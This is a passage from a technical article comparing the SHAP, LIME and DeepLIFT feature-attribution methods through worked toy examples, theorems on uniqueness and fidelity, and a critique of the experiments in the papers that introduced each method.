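$$(2 - c_0 - 2c)^2 + 2 \times 0.5\,(c_0 + c)^2 + 0.25\,c_0^2 ,$$

which gives $c = 4/3$ and $c_0 = -8/9$. The scores are about (1.33, 1.33). They sum to 2.67, whereas the SHAP and DeepLIFT scores sum to the output of 2.

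Now suppose that an infidelity test removes $a$, $b$ or both with equal probability. The true drop is 2 every time, so

$$\text{SHAP: } \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1-2)^2 + (1-2)^2 + (2-2)^2\big] = 0.67,$$

$$\text{LIME: } \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1.33-2)^2 + (1.33-2)^2 + (2.67-2)^2\big] = 0.44,$$

$$\text{DeepLIFT (Rescale): } \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(0-2)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (2-2)^2\big] = 1.33.$$

LIME does best on this test, even though it is the only one of the three methods whose scores do not add up to the output. No pair of scores could do better than 0.44. The table shows how the results change with the mix of removals.

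| Method | Scores for $a$ and $b$ | Infidelity, all three removals equally likely | Only single removals | Only both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | (1, 1) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| LIME | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0, 2) | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1, 1) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Single-feature removal | (2, 2) | 1.33 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Random, uniform from 0 to 2 | varies | 1.11 on average | 1.33 on average | 0.67 on average |

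Single-feature removal ranks first if the test only removes features one at a time, and SHAP and both versions of DeepLIFT tie for first if it only removes both together. SHAP overtakes LIME once the test removes both features more than five times in nine. The choice of measure, including the mix of removals, therefore affects which method ranks first. When the two kinds of removal are mixed equally, random scores beat DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule on average, which readers would miss in a table of the three methods alone.

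LIME's lead also depends on its kernel. If the kernel weights all combinations equally, LIME gives (1, 1), the same as SHAP. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, it gives about (1.82, 1.82) and an infidelity of 0.91, worse than SHAP's. A mistake over units would distort the comparison more. If the evaluator used the raw changes of 3 and 2 as the perturbation, with the same scores, infidelity would be 3.33 for SHAP, 4 for DeepLIFT and 8.74 for LIME, moving LIME from first place to last.

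Most of the other measures cannot separate the methods here. Removing either feature takes the output to zero, so every ranking gets the same deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Faithfulness correlation is undefined because both single removals lower the output by the same amount. LIME has the best surrogate fit, measured by its own weighted squared error, with 0.44, followed by SHAP with 1 and DeepLIFT with 2. DeepLIFT's (0, 2) is the simplest explanation, with a complexity of 0, but it assigns 0 to a feature whose removal takes the output to zero.

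Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measure should depend on what the explanation is for. Readers who want to know how deleting one word would change a prediction should give the most weight to tests that remove one feature at a time. But if they have to divide a credit score's whole shortfall among its causes, they need the attributions to add up to that shortfall, and would count LIME's extra 0.67 as an error.

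## What the theory predicts about agreement and fidelity

In their SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee present a theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP values to LIME or DeepLIFT scores. Later papers have corrected the theorem, disputed its relevance and proved limits on what users can learn from any of these scores. The mathematics also determines when the three methods must agree.

### The uniqueness theorem

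Lundberg and Lee start from the observation that all three methods produce a linear function of on/off switches,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i ,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME fits a function of this kind directly. For DeepLIFT, $\phi_0$ is the output on the reference input, and switching on a feature adds its contribution. Lundberg and Lee call such methods additive and want them to have three properties:

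- **Local accuracy.** With every switch on, $g$ equals the model's output $f(x)$. This is completeness under another name.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input being explained scores zero.
- **Consistency.** Suppose a model changes so that adding feature $i$ raises the output by at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Then the score of feature $i$ must not fall.

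Their theorem states that only Shapley values have all three properties. It rests on a 1985 result in game theory by Peyton Young, who also required symmetry, meaning that two features with the same effect in every combination must get the same score. Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry because they thought consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it does not.

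The theorem fails without symmetry. For example, we can add the features in alphabetical order and credit each with the resulting change in output. These scores sum correctly. They are also consistent, because each score is one of the feature's effects and can't fall if all of those effects rise or stay the same. But they are not Shapley values, which average over every order. Van Batenburg proves that the theorem holds if symmetry is also required.

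LIME lacks local accuracy because its scores need not add up to the model's output. DeepLIFT has local accuracy and missingness, so it must violate consistency or symmetry on some networks. With the Rescale rule, it violates symmetry on the minimum network, where it gives scores of 0 and 2 to two inputs with identical effects. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) says DeepLIFT lacks symmetry because its multipliers depend on the learned weights and on the paths from each feature to the output.

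### Turning LIME's regression into SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's other theorem, which underlies KernelSHAP, is that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when the penalty is removed and the weights come from the Shapley kernel, the formula given earlier. Van Batenburg gives a full proof of this theorem too.

The case of two features shows how it works. Let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_{12}$ be the outputs with only feature 1, only feature 2 and both features present, each minus the baseline output. The infinite weights at the two extremes force $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = v_{12}$. The two remaining combinations each have a weight of one half, so the regression minimises

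$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 - \phi_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_2 - \phi_2)^2 .$$

Substituting $\phi_2 = v_{12} - \phi_1$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{12} - v_2),$$

which is the average of feature 1's effect when it joins first and when it joins second.

With two features, any kernel that treats them alike gives the same scores, provided the scores must sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. With three, the choice of kernel can change the scores. Suppose a loan model returns 1 if the applicant has an income and at least one of two guarantors, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the income and 1/6 for each guarantor. The Shapley kernel gives equal weight to combinations with one feature present and with two. Under the same constraint, LIME-style weights of, say, 0.5 with one feature missing and 0.25 with two missing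 give scores of 7/9 for the income and 1/9 for each guarantor. The guarantors score lower because these weights emphasize the cases where only one feature is missing, and losing one guarantor makes no difference while the other remains.

### When DeepLIFT approximates SHAP

According to Lundberg and Lee, DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if its reference is the average input, the features are independent and the network is linear. Under the same assumptions, a single average input can replace SHAP's background dataset.

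DeepLIFT is exact on a linear network. On any other network one of the assumptions is false, and the argument does not bound the error. DeepLIFT still replaces each nonlinear unit with a linear one in its backward pass. Lundberg and Lee point out that its rules for doing so were heuristic, but they were writing about an early version with only the Linear and Rescale rules. Shrikumar and colleagues later presented RevealCancel as a better approximation to Shapley values.

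### Models on which all three agree

For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and a single baseline $b$, the output with only the features in $S$ present is

$$v(S) = f(b) + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i (x_i - b_i).$$

In a linear model, each feature adds the same amount whatever the others do, so its Shapley value doesn't depend on the order in which features are added. That value is $\beta_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient, $x_i$ its value and $b_i$ its baseline. DeepLIFT's Linear rule gives the same result. LIME does too, whatever the kernel width, because a linear function of the binary variables that switch features on and off fits every perturbed copy of the input exactly. If SHAP fills in missing features independently from a background dataset, $b_i$ is the feature's average in that dataset.

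LIME agrees with SHAP and DeepLIFT on a linear model only if it switches each feature between its actual value and the baseline they use, keeps all the features, and fits them without a penalty. Its quartile bins for tabular data break the first condition, and its default ridge regression breaks the last.

All three methods must also explain the same output. Logistic regression, for example, is linear in the logit but not in the probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared Shapley explanations of the probability, the log-odds and the accept-or-reject decision from a single logit or probit model. The explanations differed in the signs they gave some features and in which feature they ranked as most important.

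The argument extends to any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, even if those functions are nonlinear. SHAP and LIME then both give feature $i$ the score $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$. DeepLIFT gives the same scores if the network computes each function in its own branch. With their settings matched, SHAP and on/off LIME can therefore disagree only where features interact.

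### Slopes and contributions

Some versions of LIME do not use switches. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the feature values and fits a line to the results, so on a linear model it returns the slope $\beta_i$. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain that methods that add continuous noise recover the weights of a linear model, while LIME with switches and KernelSHAP recover each weight times the input, taking zero as the baseline. They checked this at 100 test points of a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from 20 features. Plain gradients recovered the weights, and LIME and KernelSHAP recovered the weights times the inputs.

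Slopes and contributions can have opposite signs. If a risk score rises by 0.1 per year of age and the baseline is 50, a 40-year-old's age has a slope of 0.1 and a contribution of −1. Both numbers are correct, because the slope measures how the score would change as the person gets older, and the contribution measures how being 40 rather than 50 changes it.

Han and colleagues nevertheless recommend slope methods for continuous data because they think an explanation of a linear model should return that model. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) build a similar preference into their definition of fidelity in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*. They require a positive score to mean that the output rises as the feature rises, at least close to the input, and prove that the scores of any method meeting this standard must have the same sign as the gradient. SHAP fails this standard on a linear model whenever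 a feature with a nonzero weight is below its baseline, as in the example of the 40-year-old.

This definition is coherent for someone who wants to know which way to move a feature, but it works poorly for other questions. In the saturated network, for example, the gradient is zero for both inputs, even though together they account for the whole output.

LIME's default method for tabular data falls in between. Potyka and colleagues cite a proof that, on a linear model, LIME's expected coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes, even though the surrogate never fits the model exactly.

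### From the axioms to fidelity

Lundberg and Lee describe their theorem as a strong incentive for every additive method to use SHAP values. That conclusion follows only if scores with the theorem's properties describe the model better. Consistency and symmetry are conditions on how to divide credit. Local accuracy constrains what the scores predict, but only for removing all the features at once. LIME lacks local accuracy, yet it had lower infidelity than SHAP on the minimum network when all removals were equally likely.

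Shapley values have one guarantee directly about fidelity. As noted earlier, it applies to infidelity tests that remove features with the Shapley kernel's weights. But the uniqueness theorem does not explain why that weighting should matter.

Other axioms lead to other methods. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) studies methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. All of these methods satisfy completeness and give zero to features that the function does not depend on, but only integrated gradients also treats symmetric features alike. Integrated gradients disagrees with Shapley values on the minimum network, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

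The uniqueness result also assumes a definition of a missing feature. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* argues that the definitions in use give such different scores that the result becomes meaningless. One defense is that Lundberg and Lee proved uniqueness only for a given way of switching features off, and that it holds for each one, but the theorem doesn't help users choose a definition. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) calls the choice between marginal and conditional averages controversial.

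A model that simply returns $x_1$ shows how much depends on it. Suppose $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data, and $m$ is their average. Marginal Shapley values give $x_1 - m$ to the first feature and nothing to the copy. Under the conditional definition, knowing $x_2$ is as good as knowing $x_1$, so

$$v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = x_1, \qquad v(\varnothing) = m,$$

and each feature gets $(x_1 - m)/2$. Half the credit goes to a feature that the model never reads, and yet all the axioms hold. They constrain how the scores relate to $v$, and it is $v$ that has brought in the correlation.

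*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions another critique, in which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) calculated exact SHAP values for simple models and found that they clashed with human intuition. On its own, this clash is evidence about plausibility. The copied feature is a more serious problem for fidelity, at least for users who want to know which inputs the model uses.

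### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT mainly because it lacks implementation invariance. It can give different attributions to two networks that produce the same output for every input. They point out that the random starting weights can determine which of two such networks training produces.

A small example has two inputs:

$$A = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big),$$
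$$B = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big).$$

The networks differ only in where they subtract the 1, and they always give the same output. At the input (3, 1) the output is 1, and at the reference (0, 0) it is 0. In network A, the sum entering the last unit rises by 2 while the unit's output rises by 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5, and $x_1$ scores 1.5 and $x_2$ scores −0.5. In network B, the unit that receives $x_1$ subtracts the 1, and its output rises by 2. The last unit's output rises by as much as its input, so its multiplier is 1, and the scores are 2 and −1.

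The table includes the infidelity of each attribution when the test removes $x_1$, $x_2$ or both with equal probability. LIME has the same weights as in the earlier examples.

| Method | Scores on A | Scores on B | Infidelity on A | Infidelity on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| LIME | (1.33, −0.67) | (1.33, −0.67) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
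| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

DeepLIFT's infidelity doubles even though the networks compute the same function. These networks also show that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule violates consistency. If every effect of a feature is equal in two models, consistency requires its scores to be equal too, because neither score can be lower than the other.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold for finite differences. It does hold along a single chain of units, because the intermediate differences cancel. The failure comes from units that mix several features, where there is no single correct way to divide a finite change among them.

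RevealCancel gives the right scores for both networks here, but it is not invariant in general. For example, a network can find the largest of 5, 4 and 2 by comparing two numbers at a time, computing each maximum as $\max(p, q) = q + \max(0, p - q)$, with a reference of zero. If it compares 5 with 4 first, the scores are (2.4, 1.6, 1). If it compares 4 with 2 first, they are (3, 1.5, 0.5). The Shapley values are about (2.67, 1.67, 0.67).

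The objection does not apply to LIME, KernelSHAP or Shapley value sampling, because they only query the model's outputs. It does not apply to GradientSHAP either, because gradients depend only on the function the model computes. It does apply to DeepSHAP, because DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass.

Removal tests measure only a network's outputs, and by that standard the difference between DeepLIFT's scores for A and B is an error. DeepLIFT could be defended as explaining the network's internal structure, which does differ between A and B, and that would be a reasonable aim.

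The size of the effect in trained networks is a separate question. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives an extreme case for layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of DeepLIFT. Adding a layer that left an image network's outputs unchanged moved nearly all the credit to parts of the image that could not affect the output. This example relies on a rule that passes credit only through positive contributions, so it does not carry over directly to DeepLIFT.

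### What the scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can infer from a score how the model's output would change if one feature changed slightly. An applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

A single-feature example shows the difficulty. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = \min(4x,\, 3 - 2x)$ both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But raising $x$ from the input increases $f$ and decreases $h$, so an applicant who took the positive score as advice to raise $x$ would be wrong about $h$.

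The theorem generalises this. Pick any two ways in which the model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for guessing between them from the feature's score. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of recognising one behaviour, in the worst case over all the models that show it, and its specificity is the same for the other behaviour. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

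which is no better than flipping a coin. The theorem has four conditions:

- The feature is continuous near the input.
- The baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models do not.
- The attribution is complete, and on a sum of one-feature functions it scores each function separately.

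Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients meet the last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete, or DeepLIFT, whose scores depend on more than the function the model computes. However, the models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions. On such sums, on/off LIME gives the same scores as SHAP, and so does DeepLIFT when each function has its own branch of the network. All three methods therefore fail on the same pairs of models, except for versions of LIME that report slopes.

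SHAP can still get its own quantity right under the theorem. In the example, its value of 1 is exactly how much the output rose from the baseline. The mistake is to read that number as describing nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a clinical trials study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

It is also a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the scores could predict which way the output changed and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data,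 but every method was near chance on images. The version of LIME in this experiment added Gaussian noise to the inputs and reported slopes, so its results are weak evidence about LIME with switches.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly instead. They calculate that, for a model with ten features and an output that cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs changes the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such a response over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

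### No approximation is best everywhere

Han and colleagues treat an explanation as a simple function $g$ that approximates the model $f$ over a neighbourhood of the input, defined by a rule for generating altered inputs. LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and single-feature removal all fit this description. LIME and KernelSHAP turn features on and off in the same way but weight the altered inputs differently. DeepLIFT does not fit because its attributions can depend on how the network implements $f$, which is impossible for an approximation of $f$.

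Their "no free lunch" theorem uses the smallest worst-case error that any simple function can achieve over all inputs,

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of allowed explanations, usually linear functions, and $\ell$ measures the error at $x$. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. To prove this, Han and colleagues find the input where the explanation does worst and draw a neighbourhood that stretches from the original input to that point.

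The theorem needs few assumptions, but it is rather weak. If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem implies nothing. In other cases, the bad neighbourhood may include inputs that no user cares about, so the theorem still allows one method to beat another in every neighbourhood of practical interest.

Its practical lesson is to choose the neighbourhood before the method. Even then, a close fit does not prove that the surrogate relies on the same features as the model. Potyka and colleagues imagine a credit model that penalises an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. A surrogate that used only income could match the model's outputs well and make the model look unbiased. This risk is greater when the altered inputs preserve the correlation between income and ethnicity in the data than when the method switches each feature separately.

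Han and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the best method depended on the neighbourhood. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the output. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that measure contributions did best when the experiment set those features to zero, but plain and smoothed gradients did best when it added Gaussian noise instead.

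## The tests in the papers that introduced the three methods

The ranking of the three methods depends largely on experiments rather than theory. The earliest tests are in the papers that introduced LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP, and each paper's results favour its own method. Only the SHAP paper includes a test of all three on the same network.

### LIME and the words a classifier uses

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough to interpret directly. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and trained models on 1,600 from each set to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Two of the models, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, used at most ten words for any one review, and the researchers could see which words those were. They used LIME to pick ten words for each of the 400 test reviews in each set, based on 15,000 altered copies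 of the review. They then measured recall, the share of the words the model had used that were among LIME's ten, and averaged it over the test reviews.

LIME's recall was over 90% for both models on both datasets. The test compared it with three other methods. Parzen fits one smooth approximation to the whole classifier and picks the ten words with the largest gradients. Its recall was low, probably because a single approximation has to cover thousands of dimensions. A greedy method removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, and stops when the prediction changes or it has removed ten words. It roughly matched Parzen on logistic regression but did much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect. The third method picked ten words at random.

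This test measures fidelity, because the right answers came from the models. It was easy for LIME because the classifiers' features were words, which LIME switches on and off, and because LIME looks for a short list of features and these models used only a short list. Recall also doesn't penalise wrong words. If a prediction depends on three words, LIME gets full recall for naming those three and seven irrelevant ones. Nor does recall measure whether the sizes and signs of the scores are right.

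Later theory helps explain the good result on trees. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) takes a tree that checks for particular words and writes it as a sum of products of 0/1 variables, each marking whether a word is present. It proves that LIME gives large coefficients to the words in such a product and small ones to all the others. But LIME only deletes words, so it cannot credit a word's absence, which a tree can easily rely on.

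The result may not carry over to other tree models. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) ran LIME repeatedly on tree ensembles trained on synthetic data with eight features. LIME mainly picked the features that the trees used to split the data as a whole, and missed features that mattered only for data near the input.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a user who distrusts a random 25% of the features. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, and tested how well each explanation method identified such predictions. They used four types of classifier for each dataset, including random forests and support vector machines. LIME's F1 score ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 out of 100, Parzen's from 81.7 to 94.3, the greedy method's from 45.0 to 58.1, and random selection's from 14.2 to 14.8.

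The LIME and Parzen scores can be compared directly because the simulated user treated both methods the same way, subtracting the distrusted features and checking whether the linear approximation's prediction changed. The greedy and random scores are harder to interpret. Those methods give no contributions to subtract, so the user rejected a prediction if any distrusted feature appeared in its explanation. Ten random features avoid all the distrusted ones with a probability of $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, so the user rejected nearly every prediction explained by the random method, which accounts for much of its low score.

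The other experiments in the paper involved people. In one, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. The classifier with the higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) did worse on a new set of websites (57.3% against 69.0%), because it had learned from email headers and authors' names. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people picked the better classifier 89% of the time when they saw LIME explanations of well-chosen examples. The greedy explanations also helped, but less.

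In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten predictions to 27 people with training in machine learning. After these people saw LIME's explanations, the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. LIME evidently identified the snow, but the study didn't compare it with another method, and an attribution that just highlighted bright backgrounds might have done as well.

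### DeepLIFT on digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with methods based on gradients, and did not include LIME or SHAP. They trained a small convolutional network, which scans an image with learned filters, to recognise MNIST digits with 99.2% accuracy. Their test was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they ranked each pixel $i$ by

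$$S_i(8) - S_i(3),$$

where $S_i(c)$ is the pixel's score for class $c$. They then blacked out the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, which is 20% of the image. The outcome was the rise in the log-odds of the new digit against the old one:

$$\log\frac{p_3}{p_8} = z_3 - z_8,$$

where $p$ is a class's probability and $z$ its logit. Each test used 1,000 images of the original digit.

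DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule produced the largest changes. Using the Rescale rule in some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as multiplying the gradient by the input, which suggests that saturation, the problem that motivated DeepLIFT, was rare in this network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values during the backward pass, did badly, perhaps because separating two classes depends on evidence against each class as well as for it.

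This design has an advantage over many removal tests because an 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like an ordinary 3. The altered images are therefore closer to the network's training data than photographs with random holes are. Black was also the reference for both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, so erasing pixels to black made the change that their scores describe. However, the test only erases strokes, so it doesn't assess pixels that matter because they are black.

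For the DNA experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of short patterns, called motifs, to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. They therefore knew in advance which letters should matter. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter had only GATA1, a quarter had only TAL1, and a quarter had neither. One network learned the three tasks of detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1, and detecting that both were present.

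A good attribution should give TAL1 motifs high scores on the TAL1 task and low ones on the GATA1 task. On the task that requires both motifs, each should score highly, and more so when they occur together. For each test sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues found the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the scores inside them.

Guided backpropagation times the input gave TAL1 credit on the GATA1 task, and on the joint task its scores were no higher when both motifs were present. Gradient times input scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength, then differed little among stronger matches. On the joint task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less even though the sequence contained both motifs, but DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule never did. The joint task resembles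 the minimum network from earlier, in which both inputs are necessary and Rescale credits only one.

On DNA, however, the cleanest scores came from using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer, which combines evidence from the whole sequence, and Rescale in the convolutional layers. This is probably because RevealCancel can pass credit back to noise. On MNIST, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale gave worse results, so anyone with a new network would still have to work out which combination suits it.

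The planted motifs also show what was in the data, but the network could in principle have learned something else. That risk is small here because the rest of each sequence was random and contained nothing else to learn.

### All three methods on one network

Lundberg and Lee reused the trained MNIST network from the DeepLIFT paper and its task of turning an 8 into a 3 by masking 20% of the pixels. They compared KernelSHAP, LIME, the original DeepLIFT, and the newer DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values more closely. They used 50,000 samples each for KernelSHAP and LIME, and modified LIME to switch single pixels of the digit, instead of patches, on and off.

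Lundberg and Lee averaged the change in log-odds over only 20 random images and concluded that the results favoured methods closer to SHAP values. They plotted the changes on an axis marked from 20 to 60 and gave no averages in the text. If results vary as much between images as in the DeepLIFT test, an average over 20 images is about seven times as uncertain as one over 1,000.

Lundberg and Lee added LIME to this experiment after a reviewer of their submission complained that it was missing. They had said in the submission that LIME's patches were unsuitable for the task, and the reviewer replied that changing KernelSHAP's weights could turn it into LIME. In the published version, LIME uses single pixels instead of patches.

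The methods did not all explain the same output. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained the linear layer before the softmax, normalised across the ten classes as described earlier, while KernelSHAP and LIME explained the probabilities after the softmax. The normalisation is harmless because it cancels in the difference between a pixel's scores for 8 and 3. The softmax is more of a problem, because equal changes in log-odds can produce very different changes in probability. Suppose 8 and 3 are the only serious candidates, and masking either of two pixels lowers the log-odds of 8 over 3 by 2. If the log-odds fall from 12 to 10, the probability of an 8 falls by only about 0.00004. If they fall from 1 to −1, it falls by 0.46.

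DeepLIFT therefore explained the quantity that the test measured, while KernelSHAP and LIME explained a distorted version of it. This probably put KernelSHAP and LIME at a disadvantage, so it does not account for a good result for KernelSHAP. But their gaps from DeepLIFT reflect both the method and the output it explained. The comparison between KernelSHAP and LIME is cleaner because both explained the same output and used the same number of samples.

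The SHAP paper also measured sampling error. Lundberg and Lee explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. KernelSHAP, with a lasso penalty to exploit sparsity, got close to the true Shapley value with fewer queries than Shapley value sampling. LIME could converge to a noticeably different value. This difference is an error only if the Shapley value is the right answer, since LIME was not designed to estimate it.

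### The sickness score and the three men

Lundberg and Lee also asked people on Mechanical Turk to explain simple models. In one study, 30 people saw a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. They had to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms.

SHAP averages each symptom's contribution over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added. If the fever comes first, it adds 5, and the cough then changes the score by −3. In the other order, the numbers swap. SHAP therefore gives each symptom a contribution of $(5 - 3)/2 = 1$.

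For LIME, use the same weights as in the earlier examples: 1 with no symptom removed, 0.5 with one removed and 0.25 with both removed. The symptoms are interchangeable and get the same coefficient $c$. With an intercept $c_0$, LIME minimises

$$(2 - c_0 - 2c)^2 + 2 \times 0.5\,(5 - c_0 - c)^2 + 0.25\,c_0^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2.25c_0 + 3c = 7$ and $3c_0 + 5c = 9$, so $c = -1/3$ and $c_0 = 32/9$. LIME scores each symptom at about −0.33.

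The sign flips because a symptom has two opposite effects, and the methods weight them differently. It adds 5 to the score of a healthy person and subtracts 3 from the score of someone who already has the other symptom. SHAP gives the two effects equal weight. LIME emphasises inputs close to the actual patient, who has both symptoms, so with these weights the −3 counts twice as much as the 5:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(5) = -\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

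A wider kernel would change LIME's answer. If each removal multiplies the weight by 0.6 instead of 0.5, LIME gives zero. If all combinations have equal weight, it gives +1, as SHAP does.

In the other study, 52 people heard a story about three men who earned money based on the best score any of them got on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned \$5. SHAP averages what each man adds over every order in which the men could be counted, which gives \$3, \$2 and \$0. The first man adds \$5 if he comes before the second and \$1 if he comes after, while the second adds \$4 if he comes before the first and nothing if he comes after. The comparison included DeepLIFT because a neural network can contain a maximum. Following the gradient through the maximum, the approach Shrikumar and colleagues hoped to improve on, would give the first man all \$5. LIME, with weights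 that halve for each man removed, would give about \$2.33, \$1.33 and \$0, leaving \$1.33 unassigned.

In both studies, people's answers matched SHAP much more closely than they matched the other methods. But Lundberg and Lee reported only the most common answer, so individual answers could have varied widely. The reviewer also objected that the cases had been "chosen to favor SHAP".

The wording of the task may also have favoured SHAP. Asking people to divide a score of 2 between two interchangeable symptoms encourages them to give equal shares that add up to 2, which must be +1 each. Any attribution method that satisfies completeness and symmetry would have passed. The study does not test SHAP's consistency property.

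Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation should match one from a person who understands the model. This is a stronger standard than most tests of plausibility apply, because the participants knew exactly how the score worked. What they revealed, though, is how people like to share credit. A doctor who wants to know what curing the cough would do to the score should expect a rise from 2 to 5, and SHAP's +1 points the wrong way. An infidelity test that removes either symptom or both with equal probability gives

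$$\text{SHAP: } \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1+3)^2 + (1+3)^2 + (2-2)^2\big] = 10.67,$$

$$\text{LIME: } \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(-\tfrac13+3)^2 + (-\tfrac13+3)^2 + (-\tfrac23-2)^2\big] = 7.11.$$

LIME gives the answer that people rejected, but it predicts the effects of these removals better than SHAP does. SHAP predicts the effect better if the test only removes both symptoms together.

The reviewer described another case in which SHAP's attributions would probably differ from people's. A unit computes $\max(0, a - b - 0.5)$, where $a$ is a pixel that fits the pattern the unit detects and $b$ is one that does not. If both equal 1, the unit outputs 0, just as it does on a blank input. A person might say that neither pixel mattered. SHAP gives $a$ 0.25 and $b$ −0.25, which describes the unit correctly, because $a$ alone would have made it fire and $b$ prevented that.

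### How far authors' own tests can go

A small test can show that a method fails in a particular way, no matter who runs it. In the DNA experiment, a few missed motifs were enough to show that the Rescale rule can overlook a necessary input. Rankings are less reliable, because the researchers choose the models, the measure, the rival methods and the settings, and usually know their own method best. The greedy method did poorly in the LIME paper, for example, but a simple greedy method consistently beat more complex ones in a later comparison that included both LIME and SHAP. In that comparison, Sippy, Bansal and Weld trained text classifiers to make a systematic error and checked which explanation methods could find its cause.

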